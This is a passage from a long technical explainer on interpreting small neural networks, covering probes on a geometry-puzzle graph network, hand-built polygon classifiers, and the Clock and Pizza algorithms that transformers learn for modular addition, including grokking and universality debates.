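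Mojžíšek and colleagues treat this as a sign that the network builds up geometry internally. The measurements are weak evidence, because UMAP doesn't preserve lengths or angles, and they say the method wouldn't work under PCA or in the original 128 dimensions. Once UMAP has spread the positions out as a regular grid, any four vectors that end up near the right positions will look like a square. A network that looked up all its answers in a table would pass this test too. One of the midpoint scores is also inflated, because it is the best result from trying each of the three points as the middle one.

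### What the probes found

Mojžíšek and colleagues trained small two-layer networks as probes on the constraint vectors. One probe predicted a constraint's type with over 95% accuracy. Researchers can learn little about the algorithm from this result, because each type has its own update function, so the vectors would probably differ by type even in an untrained network.

Within each type, UMAP shows smaller groups. The squares divide by whether their sides are parallel to the grid or diagonal, and the midpoints by whether the middle point or an endpoint is unknown. Reflections form four groups, two for mirror lines parallel to the grid's edges and two for diagonal ones. For these directions, a reflection doesn't need the division in the general formula. A horizontal mirror changes only the row, and a diagonal one swaps horizontal and vertical distances. The network may have learned four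 simple rules instead of one complicated formula. Or the groups may just come from the kinds of mirror line in the puzzles, since Mojžíšek and colleagues suspect that their puzzle generator influenced the grouping.

Translations form two groups, depending on whether the unknown points are B and C or A and D. Mojžíšek and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how the network handles the order of the points. But the groups also match the two sides of the translation rule when it is written as A + D = B + C. A network that treated B and C alike would fit neither D = C + (B−A) nor D = B + (C−A) better than the other, and might just add B and C and subtract A. The grouping is only a hint of this, because it comes from a UMAP picture and the puzzle generator may also have affected it.

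Another probe predicted whether each constraint was satisfied after a given round. To train it, the researchers ran the network on the 30,000 harder test puzzles for 15 rounds and recorded which constraints held after each one. They used 70% of the data for training, 20% for testing and the rest for validation, and balanced the training examples between satisfied and unsatisfied constraints. In early rounds, the probe's accuracy was above 80%. Accuracy fell in later rounds because the probe increasingly predicted "satisfied" whether or not the constraint was.

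This result bears on whether the network is an optimiser, because an optimiser needs some measure of what is still wrong. The results from the early rounds are consistent with the constraint vectors containing such a measure. The probe may fail in later rounds because most constraints hold by then, and it has learned to recognise a late round and guess that a constraint holds. The remaining violations may also be small, with a point only one position off, and hard to detect. Or the network may store the information in the LSTM memories instead. But if the network doesn't represent a violation anywhere, it has no information with which to correct the point, which would help explain why some puzzles stay unsolved.

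The last probe predicted the round number. It was accurate for the first four rounds and less reliable after that, although it did better when predictions within one or two rounds counted as correct. In longer runs, it tended to predict the final round for all the later ones. The network receives no round counter, so the probe must rely on differences in the vectors from round to round. This pattern suggests that the vectors change a lot at first and then settle, which is also how an optimiser would behave.

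### The optimisation hypothesis

Mojžíšek and colleagues propose that the geometry network might implicitly optimise an unknown objective, a formula that scores every set of guesses. Researchers studying the earlier GNN for Boolean satisfiability had a specific objective to compare it with.

That objective comes from the semidefinite relaxation. The clause "x or y", for example, is satisfied unless both x and y are false. If true is written as 1 and false as −1, and a reference value t = 1 stands for true, then the expression (3 + tx + ty − xy)/4 equals 0 when x and y are both false and 1 otherwise. The sum of these expressions over all the clauses is the number of satisfied clauses. This sum is hard to maximise because each variable can only be −1 or 1.

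The relaxation replaces x, y and t with arrows of length 1 in a high-dimensional space, and each product with the dot product of two arrows. The arrows can turn gradually. If all three are at right angles, the clause scores 0.75. If x then turns to point the same way as t, the score rises to 1. Once the arrows stop turning, the solver rounds each one back to true or false, for instance by checking whether it points more towards t or away from it. For clauses with two items, a suitable rounding method is guaranteed to satisfy at least 87.8% as many clauses as the best possible assignment.

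In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, the researchers ran their network on several hundred formulas with two-item clauses and computed the relaxation's objective from the network's own vectors after each round. They used the average vector of the items that end up true as t. The objective rose over the rounds in the examples they plotted. The vectors also separated into two clusters, one for true and one for false, as the arrows do when a formula can be satisfied.

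The comparison is some evidence that the network optimises this objective, but the objective measures solution quality, so it would rise under almost any procedure that gradually finds a good solution. It would be stronger evidence if each update moved the vectors in the direction that most increases the objective. The study does not establish how the network's messages and updates would carry out the optimisation.

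In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) found that the number of unsatisfied clauses fell quickly in the first rounds and slowly after that, as it often does in iterative optimisation. Even networks trained only to predict whether a formula can be satisfied sorted their variables into two clusters. Reading those clusters as true and false gave a correct solution for more than half of the satisfiable formulas with 40 variables.

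They also found that the network could get stuck at a solution that was only locally the best, and that different random starts sometimes led it to different solutions. A solver for the semidefinite relaxation can't get stuck this way, because the relaxation's objective is convex. If the network is optimising something, its objective must be a different, non-convex one. The same is probably true of the geometry network, which fails from some random starts and succeeds from others although each puzzle has only one solution.

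Either network could also fail for reasons other than getting stuck. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (Skenderi, 2025) attributes failures on heavily constrained formulas to bottlenecks in the graph, where information from many distant nodes has to fit into a fixed-length vector.

The satisfiability researchers hope to derive their network's update equations from an explicit objective, and they prefer a simple update function partly because it would make the derivation easier. Nobody has yet written down an objective for the geometry network, which is a worse candidate for this because it never exceeded 40% accuracy with the simpler unit.

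A first guess is the total squared violation of the constraints. A midpoint contributes the squared length of 2B − A − C, and a translation contributes the squared length of D − C − B + A. If D were at [2, 4] in the worked puzzle instead of [1, 3], the translation would contribute 1² + 1² = 2. A researcher could compute the total after each round and check whether it falls, but a falling total would have the same weakness as the rising one in the satisfiability study. Finding cases where the total predicts a surprising move, such as a point first having to move away from its correct position, would be more informative.

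Mojžíšek and colleagues suggest that an explicit objective could also make the geometry network much easier to train, because training would no longer need the correct answers. The results for satisfiability are mixed. In one of their comparisons on formulas with 40 variables, the network trained on such an objective left about half as many clauses unsatisfied on average as the one trained on known solutions, but it fully solved only 51.6% of the satisfiable formulas, compared with 68.8%.

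### Formula or imitation

Every constraint in Mojžíšek and colleagues' geometry study has an exact formula. In a report the journal published, one reviewer asked whether the network had found those formulas or only imitated their results at the "parrot level", and argued that the title and abstract overstated the results. The same reviewer doubted the value of the UMAP pictures, because their coordinates have no interpretation and any two-dimensional view loses most of a 128-dimensional space.

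The reviewer proposed testing whether the network represents the vectors B−A and C−A, along with their lengths, and uses them to compute the fourth corner of a square. This test would miss the difficult part because it assumes that three corners are known, and the fourth is then B + C − A, the same sum as in a translation. The network's puzzles give only two corners of a square, so the network also has to make a quarter turn. A better test would look for the side vector after this turn, which is (−1, −1) in the first square of the worked puzzle.

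The researchers ran experiments that another reviewer had asked for, including the curvature measurements and the comparison of LSTMs with a simpler unit, but they did not test for the formulas. They kept the title, and the published version's section on future work lists as an open question whether the update functions can recover the explicit formulas or only learn approximations.

A network could also be an optimiser, which neither applies the formula nor imitates answers. It could move four points little by little until they form a square, without computing the turned side. Such a network could get squares right that it had never seen in training.

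None of the three probes was trained to read B−A or the turned side. A researcher could easily train one that was, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that the network uses that value to compute its answer. The update function for a translation receives the vectors of A, B and C, so the constraint vector may well keep information about all three positions. If linear probes can read the three points' coordinates from it, other linear probes can read B−A and C−A, because a difference is a weighted sum. Both of these probes could score 100% whether the network computes D = C + (B−A), computes D = B + (C−A) or looks D up in a table. To tell these methods apart, the researcher would have to change the intermediate value inside the network and see whether D moves with it.

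## Reading an algorithm from the weights

The weights can help settle whether a network uses a value that a probe has found, because the weights of the later steps show which parts of a vector those steps read. But the weights are thousands of numbers, with no indication of which ones work together. Two tasks are simple enough for people to find a procedure in those numbers: deciding whether a point lies inside a polygon, and adding two numbers when sums wrap around to 0 at 113.

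### Points inside a polygon

A unit that receives a point's coordinates x and y computes a sum such as 4 − x − y. The sum is zero along a straight line, positive on one side and negative on the other. If the unit outputs 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one, it tests which side of the line the point is on. Checking whether a point is inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) takes three of these tests, one for each edge.

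| Test | Sum | At (1, 1) | At (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the left edge | x | 1, pass | 3, pass |
| Above the bottom edge | y | 1, pass | 3, pass |
| Below the sloping edge | 4 − x − y | 2, pass | −2, fail |

The output unit adds the three results and subtracts 2.5, so its sum is positive only if the point passes every test. The point (1, 1) gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and counts as inside, while (3, 3) gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and counts as outside. The textbook *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues, 2026) has a section on a similar network, a "Heaviside-network for polygons", named after the step function that turns a sum into 0 or 1.

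Someone with only this network's weights could work out the procedure by drawing the three lines and noticing that the network accepts a point only when all three units output 1. They could also predict the effect of damage. If the third unit always output 1, the network would wrongly accept (3, 3) but still reject (−1, 1).

Raw weights can be misleading because two networks with very different weights can run the same procedure. For example, multiplying all of the third unit's weights by ten gives the same line and the same answers. Requiring a point to pass every test in a list is not enough for a shape with dents, such as a star, because a point in one arm is on the wrong side of the lines through some of the other edges. A hand-built network could divide the star into triangles, test each triangle as above, and use another layer to accept any point in at least one of them.

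In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell points inside a star shape from points outside it. Its hidden units turn negative sums into zero and pass positive ones on unchanged, so each unit has a boundary where it switches on. This boundary is a straight line in the first layer, but in later layers it bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit.

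After training, the boundaries of the third-layer units traced the star's outline. The second-layer units were coarser. Each had a boundary along one of the outer edges, and together they picked out three regions outside the star. So the trained network has something like the edge tests, but it builds them up over several layers. It also has bundles of roughly parallel boundaries along the edges, while the hand-built triangle has one line per edge.

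The study focuses mainly on the centroid, a quantity that summarises how a network responds to small changes around a given input. For a network with two inputs, x and y, and one output, the centroid is the output's slope, a pair of numbers that give how fast the output changes with x and with y. Near a straight edge, the output should change fastest at right angles to the edge, so the slopes along that edge should all lie in one direction. Walker and colleagues sampled points along the star's edges and found that the centroids at those points did form straight lines. The centroids were arranged much like the sampled points at the start of training and lined up gradually.

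The researchers also removed ("pruned") units and measured how far the centroids moved. Removing units from the third layer affected the centroids around the whole outline. But they did not measure whether the network then misclassified any points, so this is only indirect evidence of which units determine the answer. A direct test would remove one unit at a time and record which points change from inside to outside. In the hand-built triangle, removing one test leaves the shape open along exactly one edge.

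They found similar patterns for a bowtie and a Reuleaux shape, which has bulging sides, and in networks with smoother units. The results give only part of an algorithm, because they locate the edge tests but don't show how the output combines them.

The polygon network is also unusually easy to inspect because its boundaries can be drawn in two dimensions. The geometry network's update function for translations receives 512 numbers, which is far too many dimensions to draw. To find a procedure in weights like those, researchers have to rewrite them in a form that makes the pattern visible, as they did for modular addition by expressing the weights in terms of waves.

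### Adding numbers as angles

In modular addition, a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 with a modulus of 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Their analysis became a template for later work. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) calls modular addition a "foundational setup" for mechanistic interpretability.

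The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units. It reads the two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers, c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

The method it learned is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. Adding 9 and 5 means adding 270° and 150°. The total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

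A network can do this with sines and cosines, which take care of the wrapping because 420° and 60° have the same sine and the same cosine. If a has the angle α and b has the angle β, two standard identities give the sine and cosine of the total:

- cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
- sin(α+β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 9 o'clock, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5 o'clock, the cosine is −0.866 and the sine is 0.5. The angle addition identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.866, which are the values for 60°.

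The network still has to turn the angle back into a number. It does this by comparing the total with the angle γ of every possible answer, using a third identity:

- cos(α+β−γ) = cos(α+β) cos γ + sin(α+β) sin γ

This score is 1 when the angles match and lower otherwise. On the clock, the score is 1 at 2, 0.866 at its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 at 8, directly opposite.

With a modulus of 113, the simplest choice is to space the numbers 1/113 of a turn apart, or about 3.2 degrees. The network can also use a higher frequency k, where each step is k/113 of a turn and counting from 0 to 113 makes k full turns. If w = 2πk/113, the number a has the angle wa (in radians), and the score for c is cos(w(a+b−c)).

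The transformer carries out the method in three steps:

1. The embedding table supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. It has a row for every number, so it can simply store these values.
2. The attention heads and hidden units multiply the values for a by the values for b and combine the products into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)).
3. The output weights multiply these by cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each answer c, and add up the scores from several frequencies.

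The second step is the hard one, because a weighted sum can't multiply two activations. The third step doesn't have this problem, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, so the network can store them as weights.

One frequency would be enough to give the right answer the highest score. But at frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(3.2°), or about 0.9985, a difference of only about 0.0015. To widen that gap, the network would need very large weights, which its training discouraged.

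At a higher frequency, different wrong answers score close to the right one. At frequency 14, the neighbours score only 0.71, but an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make 112/113 of a turn, almost a full circle. Because 113 is prime, every frequency gives some wrong answers a score this high, but which answers they are depends on the frequency. At frequency 35, an answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990. Adding the scores from the two frequencies therefore rules out that answer, and adding more frequencies rules out the others. The transformer mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

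Nanda and colleagues call the method Fourier multiplication. Other researchers call it the Clock algorithm, to distinguish it from the Pizza algorithm, a related method that some networks learn instead.

### The evidence from weights, units and ablations

The first evidence came from the embedding table. Each of its 128 columns holds 113 values, one for each number. Any list of 113 values is the sum of a constant and waves at 56 frequencies, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. Only six frequencies were strong in the trained table, whereas all 56 would be about equally strong in a table of random numbers. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of the six.

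The same pattern appeared throughout the network. The attention weights and the hidden units' activations rose and fell in waves as the inputs changed. The researchers then applied a two-dimensional version of the transform to the final scores. Of its 12,769 components, only 20 were significant, and those were the products of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies.

Repeating patterns suggest that the network uses waves but don't show how it combines them, so Nanda and colleagues looked at the weights that turn the 512 hidden units' activations into scores. They multiplied two weight tables to get a single table that links each unit to each answer. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine at each of five key frequencies, reproduced this table with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the hidden units' activations.

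The researchers then checked what those ten sums contain. For the cosine at frequency 14, the sum was about 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), which is very close to 44.1 cos(w(a+b)), as the first identity requires. That term accounted for 93.2% of the variation in the sum, and the corresponding terms accounted for between 93.5% and 98.2% in the other nine sums.

This is stronger evidence than a probe would have given, because the ten sums came from the network's own output weights and turned out to contain the quantities the algorithm needs.

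Most individual units also fit this account. Nanda and colleagues tried to describe each hidden unit with a formula made of sines and cosines at one frequency and products of pairs of them. For 433 of the 512 units, the formula accounted for more than 85% of the variation. The output weights of each group of units contained waves only at that group's frequency, so the five frequencies pass through the network almost separately.

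The attention heads do some of the multiplying. Each head divides its attention between a and b, and the share that goes to a follows a wave at a single frequency. Two of the heads copy vectors that also carry mainly that head's frequency, and multiplying these vectors by the attention weights gives products of sines and cosines. The other two heads together only amplify all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the network needs this amplification because training keeps its embeddings small.

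Finally, the researchers removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units' activations with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the formulas that depend on a+b | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove every frequency except the key ones from the scores | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
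| Keep only the ten weighted sums | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73, so the last row shows that without the ten sums, the transformer does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

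The improvements in the middle rows are large as percentages but small in absolute terms, because the loss was already tiny. They suggest that the researchers removed mostly noise, but they also mean that the clean algorithm doesn't describe the network exactly. When Nanda and colleagues wrote the scores as a sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, the sum accounted for 95% of the variation, and the network computes the remaining 5% too.

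The evidence covers the first three of the four grades of match well. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run the network on all of them, and the intermediate quantities are close to what the algorithm predicts. For the fourth grade, the ablations show that the network needs these quantities, but they don't show that replacing the angle for one sum with the angle for another would change the answer to the second sum. An interchange intervention would test this.

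Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Each used three or four key frequencies, which varied from run to run. Removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. They also tried other moduli, two-layer transformers and different amounts of training data. They concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, used some version of the algorithm. But the fit was sometimes much looser. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the sum of cosines accounted for only 64% of the variation in the scores.

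Some details of the main network remained unexplained. The study does not explain the sixth frequency in the embeddings, and a further 79 hidden units did not fit a single-frequency formula well. The researchers also left out a connection that bypasses the hidden units, because removing it did not affect accuracy. Removing it did, however, raise the loss to three or four times its original value.

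A larger gap is how the network multiplies. The two heads that multiply cover only frequencies 35 and 52, so the hidden units presumably produce the products for the other three frequencies. The formulas describe what those units output, but not how units that only set negative sums to zero can multiply.

### From memorising to generalising

Nanda and colleagues also used the same transformer to study how an algorithm develops during training. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed and often sudden improvement grokking.

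Once they knew the final algorithm, the researchers could look for signs of it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, the restricted loss and the excluded loss. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the scores. A low value means the Clock algorithm already works without the rest of the network. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. A high value means the network now depends on the algorithm even for pairs it could once answer from memory.

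During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Its loss on them fell with or without the key frequencies, so it wasn't yet using those frequencies. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which shows that the network was building the algorithm. The ordinary training and test losses hardly changed during this period, so nobody could have seen this from its answers.

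Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the test loss suddenly dropped. The total size of the weights also fell sharply, and the embeddings and output weights became more concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues interpret this last phase as a cleanup. In their view, the algorithm was already largely in place, but leftovers from memorising still disturbed the scores for unseen pairs. Before the network had removed these leftovers, the researchers could improve its accuracy on unseen pairs by removing everything except the key frequencies.

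Weight decay seems to drive the change. At every update, it shrinks all weights slightly, which favours solutions that work with small weights. Storing answers takes more memory as the number of training pairs grows, while the Clock algorithm needs the same amount however many there are. Without weight decay, the transformer never grokked, and the excluded loss showed no sign of the algorithm forming. Dropout, another technique that discourages memorising, produced grokking in some runs.

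Results with different amounts of data fit this explanation. Transformers trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 passes. With a modulus of 53, the networks had only about 840 training pairs to memorise, and they generalised only after the researchers increased the weight decay fivefold.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later version of this account, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. This version predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on few enough examples, and experiments confirmed this. Because nobody had seen this effect before, the result supports the account more strongly than an explanation of known results would.

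Nanda and colleagues could apply their progress measures only in retrospect, because they chose the frequencies by looking at the finished network. For modular addition, they mention avoiding this by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest loss, but this still requires knowing that the algorithm uses waves. They also couldn't predict when a network would grok, and they describe their explanation of why the change is so abrupt as speculative.

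### Why training finds waves

Reading the finished weights shows what the network learned but not why training produced that result. In 2025, *Alternating Gradient Flows* still described explaining precisely how these waves emerge as an open problem. The paper offers a theory of how small networks learn features during training and applies it to a two-layer network whose units square their inputs. In one experiment with a modulus of 20, the inputs represented each number as a mixture of three waves of different strengths, and the network learned the waves in steps.

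He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a two-layer network with 512 hidden units and a modulus of 23. In most experiments they trained it on every pair of inputs, which makes training more stable but rules out observing grokking. Each unit's weights settled into a wave at a single frequency. The starting angle of the wave in a unit's output weights was exactly twice that of the wave in its input weights.

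That doubling helps explain how the hidden units can multiply. Suppose a unit receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ), where φ is its starting angle, and squares the total. The square includes the product of the two cosines, which contains the term cos(w(a+b)+2φ), the wave for a+b shifted by 2φ. The output weights for c follow cos(wc+2φ), which has the same shift, so multiplying the two waves gives a term in cos(w(a+b−c)), the score used in the Clock algorithm.

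The multiplication also produces unwanted terms, most of which still depend on φ. He and colleagues found that the starting angles of the units at each frequency were spread evenly round the circle, which makes these terms cancel when the network adds up all the units. They compare this to majority voting, where the total can be reliable even though each unit's vote is not. The cancellation isn't complete. With squaring units, smaller peaks remain at the answers a+a and b+b, which for 9 + 5 on the clock are 6 and 10. He and colleagues therefore call the combined result a "flawed indicator" of the right answer, though that answer still scores highest.

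The squaring calculation is exact only for units that square their inputs, which the researchers used for most of their theory. Their main experiments used units that set negative sums to zero, as Nanda and colleagues' transformer does, and the doubled angles and even spread appeared there too. The calculation therefore shows one way hidden units can produce the products, but it doesn't establish that the transformer's units do it exactly this way.

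He and colleagues also explain how each unit gets its frequency. At the start, a unit's random weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, one that starts out strong and whose input and output angles are already close to the required relation grows much faster than the others until it dominates the unit. This would explain why different seeds lead to different frequencies. It doesn't explain why the transformer ended up with only five frequencies out of 56, because the units in this study's network covered all 11 available frequencies.

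Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this kind of analysis starts by describing the weights as waves, and so assumes part of what it should explain. They start from the training data instead. When a is 0, the right answer for each b is b itself. When a is 1, every answer moves up by one place, and so on round the circle. Shifting a wave changes only its starting angle, whereas shifting most other patterns turns them into different patterns. Wang and colleagues show that each frequency therefore develops almost independently of the others early in training, while the weights are small.

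Their equations also describe the effect of weight decay more precisely. Each unit has three sets of weights, one each for a, b and the answers. A frequency's strength in one set grows at a rate proportional to the product of its strengths in the other two, while weight decay shrinks it at a rate proportional to its own strength. In the simplest case, all three strengths equal s and the angles already line up, so s changes at a rate of Cs² − λs, where λ is the weight decay and C is a constant. The frequency then grows only if s is greater than λ/C. If no frequency in a unit exceeds this threshold, the unit's weights shrink toward zero.

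Wang and colleagues tested this on a two-layer network that trained on 80% of the pairs, with random answers for a tenth of them. Most units did shrink towards zero, and the few that grew were each dominated by one frequency. The amount of weight decay determined what the network learned:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Learned all the training answers, including the random ones, and got 0% on unseen pairs |
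| 0.0001 | Got almost 100% on the correct training answers, the random ones and the unseen pairs |
| 0.0005 | Generalised and ignored the random answers |
| 0.001 | Failed to learn |

The threshold might also help to explain why the transformer kept so few frequencies, since its weight decay was strong. But the derivation assumes very small weights, so it covers only the beginning of training, and the network it describes has no attention heads. Wang and colleagues used the same approach to predict which frequency would appear in a network trained on a different operation, XOR, and found it there. Researchers can therefore know which kind of pattern to look for before examining the weights, at least when the task is simple enough that they can write down the statistics of its training data.

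## Comparing networks trained on the same or related tasks

Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Clock algorithm in every transformer that generalised after training with weight decay. If other kinds of network learned it too, researchers could analyse one network per task and assume the rest work the same way. According to the universality hypothesis, similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal workings. Researchers often test this hypothesis on modular addition, and they still disagree about the result.

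### A second algorithm for modular addition

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. Constant attention can add the vectors for the two input numbers but can't do the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs. The constant-attention transformer still learned the task, and its embeddings also placed the numbers on circles.

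Zhong and colleagues call its method the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle. If a and b have the angles wa and wb, two standard identities give the average as

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in brackets is the point on the circle at half the summed angle. The factor in front moves that point towards the centre, or through the centre to the other side if the factor is negative. So the average's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which depends only on how far apart a and b are.

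On the 12-hour clock, several pairs add up to 2:

| Sum | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 |

All these averages lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of the other answers has its own line, and the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza's. The network has to determine which line the average is on, regardless of which side of the centre it is on.

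Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Subtracting one absolute value from another roughly doubles the angle, and a pair of ordinary hidden units can compute an absolute value. For 9 + 5, the average is (−0.433, −0.25), and the difference between the absolute values is 0.183. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.354. Treating these two numbers as a cosine and a sine gives an angle of about 63°, close to the correct 60°. The resulting scores are 0.40 for 2, 0.35 for 3 and 0.34 for 1, so the correct answer, 2, scores highest. For 1 + 1, the average is twice as far from the centre and every score is twice as large.

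The Pizza algorithm's score for an answer c is approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)). The Clock's score lacks the first factor. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm should therefore be less certain for some differences between a and b than for others. The worst case is a pair of numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The points for 10 and 4 average to the centre, and so do the points for 9 and 3, although 10 + 4 gives 2 and 9 + 3 gives 0.

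With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some nearly are. The network compensates for these near-opposite pairs by using several circles. For example, numbers that differ by 10 are 30/59 of a turn apart on the circle with frequency 3, which is almost opposite, but only 7/59 of a turn apart on the circle with frequency 17. Zhong and colleagues also found three extra circles with double the frequencies of the main ones. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together, so the extra circles are most reliable where the main ones fail. The extra circles gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own, and the researchers suspect they are left over from early in training.

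### Measurements that separate the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues based two measurements on the differences between the two formulas. One of them, gradient symmetry, compares how a small change to a's vector affects an answer's score with how the same change to b's vector affects it. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the vectors, so the two effects should be identical. The Clock algorithm multiplies the values for a by the values for b, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

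Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on a−b. It is the typical spread of that score among pairs (a, b) with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means a−b almost determines the score, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. The Clock algorithm typically gives values between 0.4 and 1.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
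|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the six largest components of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

The researchers then kept only one circle in each network's embeddings. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain values of a−b. The ordinary network also lost accuracy, but its errors didn't depend on a−b. With one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. This is strong evidence that the constant-attention network uses the Pizza algorithm, because the formula predicts both its failures and its successes.

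To see how architecture affects which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. They attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable but helping attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

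These results cover only the networks with clearly circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The standard for circularity was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used a slightly messier version of either algorithm. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and the study doesn't explain their algorithms. A new network may well use neither of the two known algorithms.

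### One general algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the conditions under which a number's remainders identify it. For example, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both of those remainders is 2, which is the answer on the clock.

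Waves can group numbers by remainder. On the clock, a wave with frequency 4 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same value at 2, 5, 8 and 11. A wave with frequency 3 repeats every four numbers and has the same value at 2, 6 and 10, so 2 is the only number in both groups.

With a prime modulus, no frequency repeats exactly like this, but some nearly do. For example, frequency 14 in Nanda and colleagues' transformer barely separates answers that are 8 apart. McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a set of numbers at which a wave has almost the same value. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and the right answer is the one that scores well at every frequency.

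McCracken and colleagues prove that, on this account, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by more than 0.1 per frequency. A modulus ten times larger needs six. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically when the researchers trained Clock-type transformers, Pizza-type transformers and simpler networks on many moduli.

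McCracken and colleagues also found that networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings use every available frequency, while adding either trained embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a few. They don't know why this happens. The finding may explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer kept five of 56 frequencies while He and colleagues' two-layer network used all 11.

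The most direct evidence for the remainder account comes from a modulus of 66, which is not prime. All the architectures favoured frequencies that divide 66 and therefore give exact sets. But networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that did not divide 66, and using the remainder theorem properly would require several that do.

Whether this settles the dispute depends on how much detail an algorithm has to include. In the general account, a network combines a few waves that each narrow down the answer. It leaves out whether the network averages points or multiplies sines and cosines, so we can't use it to predict that a Pizza network will do poorly on nearly opposite numbers. If we define an algorithm by the sequence of intermediate quantities it computes, the Clock and the Pizza are still different.

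In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that even the intermediate quantities are essentially the same. They studied the inputs to the hidden units, each of which is usually a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency. If the two waves have the same starting angle in every unit, the inputs to all the units at that frequency depend on two numbers, the coordinates of the averaged point, and the networks use the disc from the Pizza algorithm. If the starting angles are independent, the inputs depend on four numbers, the separate coordinates of a and b.

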